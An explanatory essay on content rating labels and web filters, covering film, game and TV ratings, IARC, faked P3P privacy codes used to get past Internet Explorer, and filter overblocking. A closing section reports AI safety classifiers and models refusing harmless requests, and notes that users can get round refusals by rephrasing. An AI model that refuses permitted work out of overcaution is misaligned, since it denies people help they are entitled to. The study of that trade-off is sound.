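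The recording industry also never tied its advisory label to an age, so cashiers had no age to enforce. The label usually didn't show whether the problem was swearing, sex or violence. In 2009, only two of the seven music retailers the FTC asked had a policy against selling labelled CDs to children, apart from Wal-Mart, which didn't stock them. Those two did no better than the others at preventing such sales. A policy seems to have little effect when nobody programs the till to enforce it or checks compliance afterwards.

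The surveys have no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the tills, ESRB's inspections and the embarrassment of being named in the FTC's results each contributed. They also tested only in-person sales. When the FTC looked at six retailers' websites in 2009, all six let customers buy M-rated games with a gift card, which a child could buy with cash.

### One questionnaire, many ages

Rating boards could not watch footage from millions of phone apps. In 2013 ESRB, PEGI and similar bodies founded the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), which rates apps with software. ESRB (2015) announced that Google Play and the Firefox Marketplace had adopted the system, and that the Xbox, Nintendo and PlayStation stores were expected to join later. Until then, developers who wanted to sell in several countries through Microsoft's store had to obtain and enter each country's certificate separately.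 This often took several hours, according to Microsoft's *Now available single age rating system to simplify app submissions* (2016).

According to IARC, a developer fills in one questionnaire before publishing an app in a participating store. It covers what the app contains and does, including whether users can spend money, talk to strangers or share their location. IARC's software applies each region's rules to the answers and produces an age rating and content descriptions for every region. The store receives all of these and shows customers the ones for their region. The developer also gets a certificate number, which other stores can use to fetch the same ratings without a second questionnaire.

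Suppose that a developer has made a cartoon football game with no violence, sex or swearing, in which players can buy sealed packs of random footballers. Microsoft's rules for 2026 give the ages that the two regions attach to such packs:

| Developer's answer | Europe (PEGI) | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| No violence, sex or swearing | 3 | All ages |
| Sells random items | 16 | 18 |
| Rating of the game | 16 | 18 |

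IARC's members share a set of questions about each game but apply their own moral standards to the answers. PEGI rates games that sell random items 16 by default and 18 in some cases, under a rule that took effect only in June 2026. Brazil requires an 18 for all such games. Regulators in the two places disagree about how bad these purchases are for a 17-year-old, but they don't have to settle that. They only have to accept the same answer about whether the game sells random items.

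PICS services used the same label format but asked different questions about content. Software could read any label, but it had no general way to convert one service's "violence 3" into another's age limit, because the label didn't record the facts behind the 3. IARC keeps the facts about an app or game's content and calculates ratings from them.

This approach has two limits. Some questions, such as whether violence is realistic, already contain a judgement. And a region can change how much weight it gives an existing answer on its own, but it needs a new question to rate something new. For example, PEGI's 2026 rules give at least a 7 to games that reward players for returning every day, and at least a 12 to games that punish them for staying away. Software can apply these rules only if developers have answered questions about daily rewards and penalties.

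Corrections are much easier than they were on the web, where a wrong PICS label stayed in the page header until the webmaster changed it. The member bodies monitor the ratings, as the German body USK does for its own, and send any changes to the stores electronically. Since May 2020, Microsoft has rejected new Xbox games that declare a rating in the part of the game's files where developers used to put it. An online console uses the rating in the store's records, even if the disc has a different one, and then applies the parent's limit. An offline console uses the copy it stored when it was last connected.

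IARC ratings are free for developers. If a developer answers a rating question incorrectly, the rating is usually corrected, although a store can also remove the app. This deters wrong answers less than ESRB's fines do, so accuracy depends largely on later checks.

IARC also had more legal backing at the start than the American schemes. Several countries already required ratings, so stores needed a cheap way to comply. Australia accepts decisions from approved tools that use "logic rules and algorithms", according to Australian Classification's *How a rating is decided*. South Korea accepts the questionnaire's rating for most games, but not for those it rates 19+. Microsoft blocks those games from its Korean store until the developer gets a certificate from the national rating committee. Breaking the Korean rules can bring a fine of 20 million won or two years in prison.

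IARC says that over 19 million games and apps, from more than three million developers, now carry its ratings. Archer's best guess was that fewer than 10,000 websites carried ICRA labels.

### A chip in every television

The V-chip's limited success suggests that reader software was not what ratings lacked. The Telecommunications Act of 1996, which included the Communications Decency Act, required television makers to build in a chip that could block programmes by rating. Since January 2000, every new set sold in the United States with a screen of 13 inches or more has had one. As with games, Congress gave the industry a year to write its own ratings, and the networks did so. They rate their own programmes, except for news and sport, and send the rating as a code in the broadcast signal. The chip compares the code with a limit set by the parent.

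So most American homes soon had both labels and a device to read them. But in a 2007 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health research charity, only 16% of parents said they had ever used the V-chip. Of those who had bought a television since the start of 2000, 57% did not know it had a V-chip.

Of the parents who tried the chip, 71% called it very useful. Parents also cared about ratings in general. When the FTC surveyed about 1,000 parents in 2009, 76% said they checked a film's rating all or most of the time before letting a child see it for the first time. The MPA (2026) reported that 91% of parents thought its ratings helped them choose. The MPA has an interest in that answer, and parents may exaggerate their diligence in any survey, but exaggeration is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the 76% who said they checked film ratings and the 16% who had used the chip.

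Film ratings require much less effort from parents than television ratings do. A film's rating is on the poster, and a cinema that enforces it will turn a child away even if the parent has never heard of the rating. Congress made the V-chip compulsory but left it switched off, so it does nothing until a parent learns that it exists, finds the right menu, chooses a password and works out what TV-PG or TV-14 means.

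### Better labels or stronger gatekeepers?

The quality of the labels doesn't explain which ones lasted. Martin reported growing dissatisfaction with the film ratings because they were subjective, secretive and too broad. Critics have also long accused the ratings board of favouring the big studios, but the ratings have lasted nearly sixty years. RSAC published its criteria and its labels gave more detail, but the system failed for both games and websites.

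The film industry accidentally ran a fairer test when it began to sell DVDs, which kept the label but removed the gatekeeper. The studios, raters and ratings were the same as in cinemas, but many shops stocked unrated discs, while many cinemas would not show unrated films. Studios released unrated versions of films that had been R-rated in cinemas, sometimes with scenes they had cut to get the R. In 2007, among the twelve best-selling violent films available in both versions, the unrated disc outsold the rated one by about eight to one on average. The missing rating had become a selling point, and some advertisements boasted that the new footage had been too strong for cinemas.

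Game ratings had a similar problem on mobile phones. In 2009 the big American console retailers all had policies on M-rated games, but AT&T, Sprint and Verizon sold mobile games on their websites without any rating information. Some mobile games on sale at the time were versions of console games that ESRB had rated M. The phone companies didn't ask for ESRB's ratings, even though the ratings were no worse on a phone than on a console. Google's app store had its own maturity levels and added ESRB's ratings only in 2015, with IARC.

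Political pressure is the main rival explanation. Turner Lee (2024), in *Can social media companies engage in self-regulation?*, argues that the film, music and game industries adopted labels in response to public and political demands, and that social media companies could now do the same. Pressure explains why most of these schemes began, but it explains less well which ones survived, because RSAC and ESRB grew out of the same hearings and the same bill, and the web companies that created PICS were also trying to prevent legislation.

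Most publishers have no reason of their own to label their work, and gatekeepers' refusal to carry unrated work has been far more effective at getting them to do so than better categories. Some publishers do have their own reasons, such as the adult sites that use the RTA tag although no browser or host requires it. Gatekeepers also can't make a poor label good, as music shops found with a sticker that gave no age.

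Microsoft had said a rating system required browsers to refuse unlabelled websites, but a browser that did this in 1997 would have blocked nearly the whole web, and its users would have switched to another. Cinemas could turn away unrated films in 1969 and still show everything the major studios made, because those studios had all agreed to submit their films. Google had a similar problem to the browser makers in 2015, with more than a million apps already in its store. But every developer had an account with Google and wanted to keep selling there, so Google could send them all the questionnaire and warn that it might block unrated apps in some countries. Microsoft couldn't put the same pressure on website owners, who needed nobody's permission to publish.

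## Do publishers rate their own material truthfully?

ICRA's staff told doubters that webmasters had very little reason to mislabel a site on purpose, because adult sites did not want children as visitors and family sites did not want to be labelled as anything else. Archer often said this himself and still believed it in 2009. He described the number of deliberately and persistently mislabelled sites as "always tiny".

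ICRA had little way of knowing whether publishers labelled their sites truthfully, because it did not routinely check labels. It followed up complaints, but these were extremely rare, and would have been rare even if many labels were false, because so few parents used a filter that read them. A webmaster with something to hide could also leave the label off. ICRA did spot-check sites that had paid for a manual check, and its software confirmed every week that their labels were still in place, but a publisher who pays for an inspection is unlikely to be lying. Archer thought that parents would never trust unchecked labels and that any future system would have to monitor them.

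There seems to be no independent audit of ICRA's labels, but researchers have audited several other labels that publishers write themselves and found many problems. The clearest case is a privacy label that websites posted to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies.

### A code to get past the browser

In 2002, W3C published the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), a machine-readable format for websites to state what data they collected, why, who received it and how long they kept it. A site's full policy was a separate file, but the site could also send a short version for its cookies, which are small files that a website stores in a visitor's browser, often to recognise the visitor later. The short version was a string of three- and four-letter codes. For example, `PHY` meant that the site collected names, addresses or phone numbers, and `TEL` meant that it might use them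 for telemarketing.

Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 used the short version to decide which cookies to accept. On the default setting, which most people never changed, the browser rejected third-party cookies (those from a company other than the site on the screen) if they came without a code, or if the code showed that the company collected personal details without offering a choice. Blocking unlabelled cookies gave sites a strong reason to add a label. By August 2010, 48 of the 100 most visited websites were sending a code, whereas most of the companies on ICRA's own board had never labelled their sites.

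But the browser checked only for combinations of codes that it was set to reject. It ignored invalid codes and did not check for missing required ones, so almost any string of letters would get a cookie accepted.

Leon, Cranor and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, measured how many sites took advantage of this. They collected codes from 33,139 websites and used software to check for nonexistent codes, missing required codes, and conflicting codes, such as a telemarketing code on a site that says it collects no phone numbers.

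| Group | Sites sending a code | Sites with errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites | 33,139 | 11,176 | 34% |
| Sites with a TRUSTe privacy seal | 391 | 134 | 34% |
| 100 most visited sites | 48 | 21 | 44% |
| Advertising networks with an opt-out | 11 | 1 | 9% |

The browser would have accepted about 98% of the faulty codes. TRUSTe, which certifies websites' privacy practices, was presumably not checking the codes, because the sites with its seal had codes as bad as everyone else's. The 34% figure exaggerates how many publishers were at fault, because some companies sent the same bad code from many sites. Tripod, a web host, accounted for 23% of the faulty codes. The error rate is 24% when counted by domain.

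Some of the codes were never meant to describe anything:

| Code | Who sent it | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| `AMZN` | Amazon | Nothing, as there is no such code |
| `HONK` | Facebook, in 2009 | Nothing |
| `DSP LAW` | Facebook, in 2010 | There are ways to resolve a privacy dispute, and the privacy policy refers to a law |
| `CAO PSA OUR` | 2,756 sites | Visitors can see some of their data, which the site uses for research under an ID code and shares only with firms that help it. What it collects, and for how long, is missing |
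| `NOI ADM DEV PSAi COM NAV OUR OTRo STP IND DEM` | 4,360 sites | A complete policy, which starts by saying that the site keeps no information identified with the visitor |

The code `CAO PSA OUR` came from Microsoft's support site. Internet Explorer sometimes mistook part of a site's own page for third-party content and blocked its cookies, and Microsoft recommended this invalid code as a workaround. The long code came from a blog post on the website of O'Reilly, a technical publisher, which promised that the code would get a cookie past any privacy setting.

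The long code is valid, so the software did not count it as an error. Leon and colleagues checked by hand 30 of the 4,360 sites that used it, including those of Harvard's economics department and a member of Congress. They could find no privacy policy for human readers on 15 sites, and none of the policies on the other 15 properly matched the code. If the remaining sites are similar, the share of bad codes rises from 34% to about 47%.

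In 2012, Microsoft accused Google of bypassing Internet Explorer's privacy settings in this way. Whetstone, in *Google Responds To Microsoft Accusations About Bypassing IE Privacy Setting*, replied for Google that it was impractical to comply with P3P and still offer newer features, such as Facebook's "Like" button or signing in to other websites with a Google account. Whetstone also pointed out that Microsoft's live.com and msn.com had faulty codes too. That was a fair criticism, but an honest label was still possible, because P3P had a code for purposes outside its vocabulary, which referred people to the site's written policy. However, the browser might have blocked the cookie of a site that used P3P honestly.

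### Mistakes without a motive

Many labels are wrong even though the publisher gains nothing from the error. Internet Explorer's cookie blocking did not depend on P3P's full policies, so a site had little reason to falsify one. Yet an earlier study, which Leon and colleagues cite, found syntax errors in 73% of 14,720 full policies. It also compared the full policies of 21 popular sites with their written privacy policies and found conflicts at every site. When a format is this hard to use, a high error rate is weak evidence of dishonesty.

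Some of the faulty cookie codes also look like mistakes. Webmasters wrote `TIA` for `TAI`, or used `CUS`, which had been in an early draft of the standard. Facebook's `HONK` was not a typo. It shows that Facebook wasn't trying to describe its cookies, but not whether it wanted to mislead anyone about them.

Leon and colleagues could only infer motives from patterns. P3P required every site with a code to have a full policy, but only 10% of the sites with faulty codes had one, compared with 27% of the others. They concluded that most errors came from webmasters who wanted to avoid the cookie filter and did not consider whether the code was accurate. That seems right, but the description fits both an advertiser tracking people across the web and a university webmaster trying to get a page to load, and an audit of the codes can't distinguish them.

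Phone apps offer better evidence about ordinary mistakes, because two stores once rated the same games in different ways. Before Google Play joined IARC, developers chose one of four maturity levels for their own apps, and Google rarely checked the choice unless users complained. Apple reviewed ratings before an app went on sale. In *Is This App Safe for Children?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues compared 1,464 games that were in both stores in 2012. If Apple's ratings were correct, developers rated 72% of the games correctly on Android, 18% too high and 10% too low.

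Developers rated games too high almost twice as often as too low, even though rating a game too high works against their own interests. Some seem to have thought the rating measured difficulty, and gave chess games a "medium maturity" rating because young children can't play chess. Others weren't sure whether hunting counted as violence or whether the word "boyfriend" was suggestive, and apparently chose the higher level to be safe.

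The 10% makes lenient ratings look rarer than they were. Apple put most of the games in its lowest category, and a developer can't give those too low a rating. Among the 415 games that Apple placed higher, developers underrated 142, or 34%. Chen and colleagues' figures also allow a breakdown by level:

| Apple's rating | Games | Rated lower on Android | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9+ | 155 | 76 | 49% |
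| 12+ | 229 | 60 | 26% |
| 17+ | 31 | 6 | 19% |

If developers had mostly been hiding things, I'd expect the opposite pattern, since the games with the strongest content had the most to hide.

There were only 31 games in the top category, but the pattern suggests that most of the disagreement was over mild content, where the categories are vaguest. Apple's ratings are also an imperfect standard, because they were more lenient than its published rules. Those rules put frequent horror at 17+, for example, but Apple rated it 12+. More of the Android ratings might have been too low if judged by the published rules.

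Even a careful publisher can't give a correct answer for some categories. ICRA asked whether a site contained gambling, but didn't say whether a national lottery counts. Richard Clayton, a long-time critic of labelling, liked to cite a page on the British Home Office's website about public attitudes to drugs, which quoted members of the public swearing. Like most publishers, the Home Office used one label for its whole site. That label would have been false if it omitted the swearing, but declaring the swearing would have given a misleading impression of the site.

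### Labels that the rules did not require

American television networks can add letters for particular content, such as V for violence, to a programme's age rating. Kunkel, Farinola and colleagues (2002), in *Deciphering the V-chip*, compared the ratings with what was shown on ten of the most watched channels. The age ratings were reasonable, but most programmes with violence, sex or adult language lacked the matching letters. In more than 1,000 hours of television studied for the team's earlier report, 79% of shows with violence had no V and 92% of those with sexual behaviour had no S, according to *Study*, a press release on that report (Kurosaka, 1998). A parent who set the V-chip to block shows with a V would have blocked only about one violent show in five.

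The networks could leave out many of these letters without breaking any rule. NBC had refused to use them at all. The letters' meaning also depends on the age rating. A V means moderate violence on a TV-PG show but intense violence on a TV-14 show, so a TV-14 show with moderate violence doesn't qualify for a V. Kurosaka lists both NBC's refusal and the design of the system among the causes.

A later audit was less favourable to the age ratings. *Industry Television Ratings for Violence, Sex, and Substance Use* (2016) covered 323 episodes of 17 shows and found that violence was about as common in shows for younger children as in those for adults. Only sex and gory violence increased steadily with the age rating. The study probably disagrees with Kunkel's team partly because it timed violence in seconds, while ratings are supposed to reflect its intensity. It also found that the ratings were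 poor guides to drinking and smoking, but the system has no letter for either.

Missing labels on games call for the same caution. Since 2020, ESRB and PEGI have had a label for games that sell loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents, such as the packs of footballers in the earlier example. *Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) checked 100 popular Google Play games with loot boxes and found that 71 did not have the label. This is weak evidence of widespread lying, because IARC required the label only for games submitted for rating after February 2022, and most of the popular games were older.

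Xiao also compared the two rating boards. Of the games that at least one board had labelled, 60.6% lacked the other's label, but a fairer method reduced this to 16.1%. Most of the mismatches arose because ESRB refused to relabel older games. Only five were clear cases of a board missing loot boxes that it should have found. *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels*, a follow-up, found unsatisfactory labelling on the Epic, Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft stores as well. Parents can't rely on a label that is missing from most of the games it applies to, whatever the reason, but these figures reflect the boards' rules more than developers' honesty.

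### When does a false label pay?

A publisher that cares only about money will lie on a label if:

**gain > chance of discovery × penalty**

The gain from lying is the extra profit compared with an honest label, and the penalty includes lost sales as well as fines. Suppose hiding a scene from a ratings board is worth $300,000 to a publisher, and discovery would cost it $1 million. Lying is then profitable on average if the chance of discovery is below 30%.

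With P3P, a false privacy code could let a site set a cookie that the browser might otherwise have blocked. A simple program could find thousands of faulty codes, but sites faced almost no penalty for them. Regulators from several countries had agreed in 2002 that a P3P policy was legally binding, but by 2010 the FTC had still not taken action against any company over a deceptive machine-readable policy.

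Private lawsuits didn't achieve much either. Amazon's users sued it over its cookies and its P3P code, but a federal court dismissed their claims in 2011 because they had not alleged any harm. The court also indicated that the broad disclosures in Amazon's written privacy policy would probably outweigh a misleading code, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *The Cookie Crumbles for Amazon Privacy Plaintiffs* (2011). When the users tried again, the judge rejected their fraud claim but allowed one under a state consumer protection law, as IAPP's *Judge Says No Economic Harm, Allows Suit To Proceed* (2012) reported. The two sides settled that November on undisclosed terms, according to Inside Privacy's *Amazon Settles Flash Cookie Lawsuit* (2012), so the case never established a penalty for a false code.

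The browser penalized the wrong companies. It blocked the cookie of an advertiser that truthfully admitted to collecting personal details without offering a choice, but allowed the cookie of a company that sent `AMZN`. Leon and colleagues thought there would be far fewer errors if Internet Explorer checked for them, though they accepted that errors software can't easily detect might become more common. Such checks would have eliminated `AMZN` and `HONK`, but any site could then have switched to the long code from the O'Reilly blog, which was valid and just as uninformative.

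The advertising networks don't fit the theory very well. They depended on third-party cookies more than anyone, yet only one of their 11 codes had an error. Networks that offer an opt-out may be more careful than the rest, or their codes may have been valid but false; 11 codes are too few to tell.

Unlike the sites that used P3P, adult sites have no incentive to lie about their content, even if nobody checks, because they gain nothing by attracting children. This supports ICRA's argument about incentives but hardly tests it, because the only evidence that adult sites labelled themselves honestly is Archer's impression. The RTA tag can't settle whether they did, because an adult site that wants to get past a filter leaves the tag off.

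Television provides a better test because the gain from a lenient rating varies from show to show. Hamilton, in *Who Will Rate the Ratings?*, found that warnings on network films between 1987 and 1993 cut the audience aged 2 to 11 by 14% and had no effect on the number of teenagers and adults watching. Advertisers on evening films weren't paying to reach young children, but some withdrew from films with warnings because they feared being associated with violence. Networks therefore had the most to lose from strict ratings on the shows with the most expensive advertising.

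Hamilton compared the networks' ratings in early 1997 with those of the Parents Television Council, a pressure group that favours "traditional values". The group put 24% of episodes in its worst category, while the networks gave only 11% a TV-14, the strictest rating they used. For shows in the group's worst category, a 30-second advertisement cost an average of $253,000 on those the networks rated TV-PG, a milder rating, and $198,000 on those they rated TV-14. These prices date from before the ratings began, so the ratings can't have caused the difference. HBO and Showtime, which carry no advertising, used ten content labels, including separate ones for graphic violence and rape.

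The condition predicts all of this, although the most expensive shows may also have been somewhat milder than the others in the group's worst category. The chance of discovery was also low. Kunkel (2001) told a Senate committee that none of the boards overseeing media ratings had been vigorous, and that people from the industry dominated all of them.

Game publishers risk much more, because shops and console makers act on the ratings. In 2005, players found a sex scene in the files of *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, which ESRB had rated M. The game's makers had disabled the scene but left it on the disc, and a small download made it playable. That July, ESRB changed the rating to Adults Only. Most large American retailers refuse to stock games with that rating, so they stopped selling it. The publisher, Take-Two, had to stop production, prepare a version without the scene and lower its sales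 forecast. The new rating came nine months after the game's release, when millions of people already had a copy.

Developers of games with loot boxes have more to gain from a false answer now than when Xiao checked their labels, because the label did not affect a game's age rating then. Under PEGI's new rule, disclosing loot boxes can raise the rating, and a false answer still usually leads only to a correction. Unless the rating boards check more games or punish false answers more severely, more developers of games with loot boxes will probably say that their games have none.

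## How much harmless material gets blocked?

Filters also block harmless pages when nobody has lied about their content. A label may cover a whole site although only one page deserves it. The person or program that sorts pages into categories, called a classifier, may choose the wrong one. Or the filter may work correctly but be set more strictly than its users need. The reader is blocked in all three cases, but the first calls for finer labels, the second for better sorting and the third for a looser setting.

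### One label for many pages

The Home Office's site had one page that quoted swearing, so any label for the whole site would have made a filter err. Suppose such a site has 1,000 pages. If the label lists swearing, a filter set to block swearing also hides the 999 clean pages, and if it doesn't, the filter lets the one page with swearing through.

ICRA let publishers label a directory or a single page instead (Van Bastelaer, De Keyser and Samyn, *Comparison of Rating Initiatives*, 2002), but few did. According to Archer, ICRA's last vocabulary, from 2008, had a term for material that discusses facts and issues in a way that assumes an adult audience. That term would have suited the Home Office page well, though not the whole site, but ICRA never put it into use.

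Yahoo's French site had the opposite problem. Its label rated the site zero for nudity, sex, violence and language, and applied to everything under that address. Van Bastelaer and colleagues pointed out that the zeros described only the front page, not the websites Yahoo listed.

Companies that rated other people's sites took the same shortcut. The best account of their methods comes from a lawsuit over the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) of 2000, which required schools and libraries that received certain federal funds to install filters. In its 2002 ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found that filter companies usually categorised a site by its main address and applied that category to the pages below it. Every company questioned in the case put all of Playboy's site in an adult category, including the interviews with politicians that RSAC's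 director had wanted students to be able to read. N2H2's filter, Bess, classed every page of the magazine Salon as "Sex, Profanity" because Salon ran a regular column about sex. Some companies also blocked numerical internet addresses, even though thousands of unrelated sites may share a single address.

These companies had between eight and a few dozen people to review pages by hand, while the web grew by about 1.5 million pages a day. Blocking whole sites let them keep up, but it also meant blocking pages nobody had looked at.

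### Stricter settings

The clearest evidence on settings comes from a 2002 study of health information in the medical journal JAMA, by Caroline Richardson, Paul Resnick (the designer of PICS) and colleagues. They searched for 24 health topics, such as birth control, as a teenager might, and also for pornography. They then ran the results through six filters common in schools and libraries, as California Healthline's *Internet Filters Often Block Sexual Health Information, Study Finds* reported. On average, the filters blocked these shares:

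| Setting | Health pages blocked | Pornographic pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 1.4% | 87% |
| Intermediate | 5% | 90% |
| Most restrictive | 24% | 91% |

The strictest setting blocked only four more of every hundred pornographic pages than the loosest did, but about 23 more of every hundred health pages. The choice of setting affected how much health information was blocked far more than the choice of product did.

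The averages also don't show how much blocking varied by topic. At the intermediate setting, the filters blocked 20% to 27% of the results for some terms related to sexuality, according to PBS (2002). A teenager would have lost a good part of the results for condoms but very few for diabetes.

Schools and libraries could have avoided most of this by choosing the loosest setting, but only one of the 20 systems the researchers surveyed had done so. Resnick wanted institutions to choose their settings through a public process. An administrator who picks a strict setting probably hears complaints about pornography that gets through but hears little from students who couldn't open a page about contraception.

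### Mistakes in sorting

Both sides in the CIPA case tried to measure how often filters were wrong. The government's consultant, Cory Finnell, took the logs of three public libraries and checked the blocked sites against the filter companies' own definitions.

| Library | Filter | Blocked sites judged | Wrongly blocked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacoma, Washington | Cyber Patrol | 836 | 53 | 6.3% |
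| Westerville, Ohio | Websense | 185 | 27 | 14.6% |
| Greenville, South Carolina | N2H2 | 1,607 | 87 | 5.4% |

The court treated these shares as minimum estimates. Library users knew about the filters and may have avoided borderline sites. Finnell counted each site once, no matter how many people had tried to open it, and kept no copies of the pages. At trial, Finnell admitted that some of the sites marked as correctly blocked had only harmless material, and suggested that the sites had changed since the study. The filters' definitions were also much broader than the law's. CIPA covered only images, and for adults it covered only obscenity and child pornography, but the filters also blocked ordinary nudity.

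The plaintiffs' expert, Benjamin Edelman, looked for mistakes more directly. He collected more than 500,000 web addresses, mostly from sections of Yahoo's directory that had nothing to do with sex, such as "Government", and ran them through four filters. He found 6,777 that at least one filter blocked as sexual. The blocked sites included those of an orphanage in Honduras, a cancer treatment centre, a support group for amputees and a fly-fishing business in Alberta. Library specialists reviewed a random sample and judged 68% of it suitable for a public library.

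Edelman's list proves that filters made thousands of mistakes, but it can't give an error rate for the web because he looked for pages that filters were likely to get wrong. Finnell's method had the opposite bias. The court found both useful and concluded that any filter good enough to stop most pornography would also block a lot of lawful speech.

### Why most blocked pages can be harmless

When harmful pages are rare, most of the pages a filter blocks can be harmless, even if it blocks only a small share of all harmless pages. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 pages are harmful, and a filter blocks 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It would block 90 harmful pages and 495 harmless ones.

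| | Pages | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,900 | 495 |
| Total | 10,000 | 585 |

About 85% of the blocked pages (495 of 585) are harmless, because harmless pages outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1. If 1,000 of the pages were harmful, the same filter would block 900 of them and 450 harmless ones, so only a third of the blocked pages would be harmless.

So "overblocking rate" can mean either the share of harmless pages that a filter blocks or the share of its blocks that are wrong. In the first example, these are 5% and 85%. A filter company can advertise the 5% while a campaigner complains about the 85%, and both are telling the truth. Finnell's percentages are shares of blocked sites, so they aren't comparable to the 5%.

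A study for another lawsuit found the same pattern on the real web. The Child Online Protection Act (COPA) of 1998 would have made commercial pornography sites check visitors' ages, and the Justice Department had to show that filters at home would not do the job as well. It commissioned a study designed by the statistician Philip Stark. Stark, in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*, describes how a team sorted tens of thousands of pages by hand, drawn from search engines' indexes and from the results of real searches, and then tested filters on them. The filter that blocked the most pornography, AOL's setting for older teenagers, produced these results:

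| Where the pages came from | Adult pages in the source | Adult pages blocked | Clean pages blocked | Clean pages blocked for each adult page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's index | 1.1% | 91% | 23% | 22 |
| Results of a sample of searches | 1.7% | 94% | 13% | 7.6 |
| Results of the most popular searches | 14.1% | 99% | 20% | 1.1 |

The filter blocked a similar share of clean pages in the first and last rows, but it made about 20 times as many mistaken blocks for each correct one in the index as in popular searches. Most of that difference arose because pornography was rarer in the index. A filter's record therefore depends on who uses it and what they look for, and a test on one set of pages is a poor predictor of how it will do on another.

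The government wanted filters to look bad, and the study used settings that made them look worse. AOL's setting was designed to block violent pages too, so some of the blocks counted as mistakes were intended. The judge rejected the study's overblocking figures for this reason. Other products did much better. SafeEyes blocked 84% of the adult pages in Google's index and only 3.3% of the clean ones. But because only 1.1% of the pages in the index were adult, SafeEyes still blocked between three and four clean pages for each adult page it blocked.

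British filters gave a similar result ten years later. In 2013 the government persuaded internet providers to ask customers whether they wanted filtering, while mobile networks generally had it on already. In *An Investigation into the Performance of UK Internet Providers' Web Filters*, Rowe and King (2015) used millions of test requests sent through filtered connections and compared the results with each provider's list of banned categories and a web directory compiled by volunteers. The eight filters blocked only 0.2% to 0.6% of the pages that should have been open (the study's abstract gives 2% to 6%, which doesn't match its results). But the share of blocks that were wrong ranged from 52% at TalkTalk to 92% at Vodafone.

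Those last figures are probably too high. The volunteers had filed some alcohol sites and other adult material under innocent headings, so a correct block could count as a mistake. The filters also missed a lot. TalkTalk had the lowest share of mistaken blocks but stopped only 18% of what its own rules banned.

### Filters against labels

Defenders of filters can accept that filters block harmless pages and still prefer them to labels, because a filter can classify pages that publishers haven't labelled. Even a filter that wrongly blocks a quarter of harmless pages lets a child see far more of the web than one that blocks every unlabelled page.

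A tag that only adult sites use blocks almost nothing harmless, so the case for preferring filters to such a tag is weaker. In Stark's tests, Norton's default setting blocked 40% of the adult pages in Google's index and 1.4% of the clean ones. A tag on 60% of adult pages, as in the earlier hypothetical example, would have blocked more adult pages and fewer clean ones. But nobody knows how many adult pages actually carry the RTA tag, and no comparable tag exists for self-harm or violence, where publishers have less reason to use one. It makes sense to use tags and classifiers together, as many filter makers already do.

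### Who gets blocked

The pages on Edelman's list followed no clear pattern, and the court found it hard to tell why the filters had blocked many of them. Mistakes like these can affect anyone with a website. *Collateral Damage in the War Against Online Harms*, a 2019 report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, gives wedding sites, photographers, builders and drain unblocking services their own headings among its problem categories. It also has a heading for the "Scunthorpe problem", in which software finds a rude word inside an innocent one.

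Other errors repeatedly affect the same groups, because pages that help people with a problem use the same words as pages that cause it. The report's other headings include support for victims of domestic violence and sexual abuse, counselling and mental health, and LGBTQ+ sites. Rowe and King found that Sky and O2 blocked a support site for men who had suffered abuse, and that BT, whose filter covered tobacco, blocked a site helping gay, bisexual and transgender people to stop smoking.

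It is hard to say whether BT's classifier made a mistake there or its category was too broad. EFF (2003), a study of filters in American schools, counted pages put in the wrong category together with pages in the right category that did not merit blocking. For every page that the filters blocked as advertised, they blocked at least one inappropriately. A more accurate classifier would fix only the miscategorized pages. Fixing the other kind of error in a case like BT's requires a category that separates support for people who self-harm from material that encourages self-harm.

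None of these studies gives a reliable error rate for each group. Complaints come from people who noticed a block and reported it, so a long list of blocked LGBTQ+ sites is evidence of a recurring problem but doesn't measure its size. The health study is stronger evidence because the researchers chose the searches before they knew which pages the filters would block.

### False alarms in AI

AI companies now run classifiers on chatbot conversations, where the same arithmetic applies and the harms are even rarer. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that screens users' requests and the model's answers, mainly for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An early version was very hard to get past but refused too many harmless requests. The next version raised the refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++*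 (2026) reports that the successor to this system had a refusal rate of 0.05% on ordinary traffic.

That is a large improvement, and the false alarm rate is much lower than that of most web filters in Stark's tests. But suppose one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 90% of those and wrongly stops 0.05% of the rest. In a million conversations, it stops 90 harmful ones and about 500 harmless ones, so about 85% of the blocks are mistakes. This is the same share as in the web example, because the false alarm rate and the proportion of harmful material are both a hundred times lower. The mistakes presumably fall mostly on people with legitimate questions about biology and chemistry, such as students and laboratory staff, so the false alarm rate for them must be well above the average.

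Models also refuse harmless requests when there is no separate classifier. *OR-Bench* (2025) tested 32 models on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about dangerous substances that have an innocent purpose. Models that refused more toxic prompts mostly refused more harmless ones too. The CIPA court described the same trade-off for web filters, although a newer model can refuse more toxic prompts and fewer harmless ones than an older one. Because the prompts were chosen to be difficult, the refusal rates are a poor guide to how often ordinary users are refused.

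A chatbot's mistaken refusal is often easier to get around than a web filter's mistaken block, because the user can explain why they are asking and try again. That option also helps people who lie about their purpose, so a company that fears serious misuse has a reason to remove it.

### Appeals and published lists

In 2002, filter companies treated their full block lists as trade secrets, so nobody outside the companies could see them. The companies didn't usually tell website owners about a block, so an owner could appeal only after finding it by testing the site's address in each filter. Most companies never rechecked a page unless somebody asked.

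Edelman's list became an unplanned test of the effect of publicity. He posted the blocked addresses on his website in October 2001 and retested them the following February and March. Cyber Patrol still blocked only 7% of the pages it had blocked before, compared with 55% for N2H2 and 76% for Websense. Edelman's records showed that an employee of Cyber Patrol's maker had visited the list. The company evidently agreed that most of the blocks were wrong, and could correct them within months once somebody had found them.

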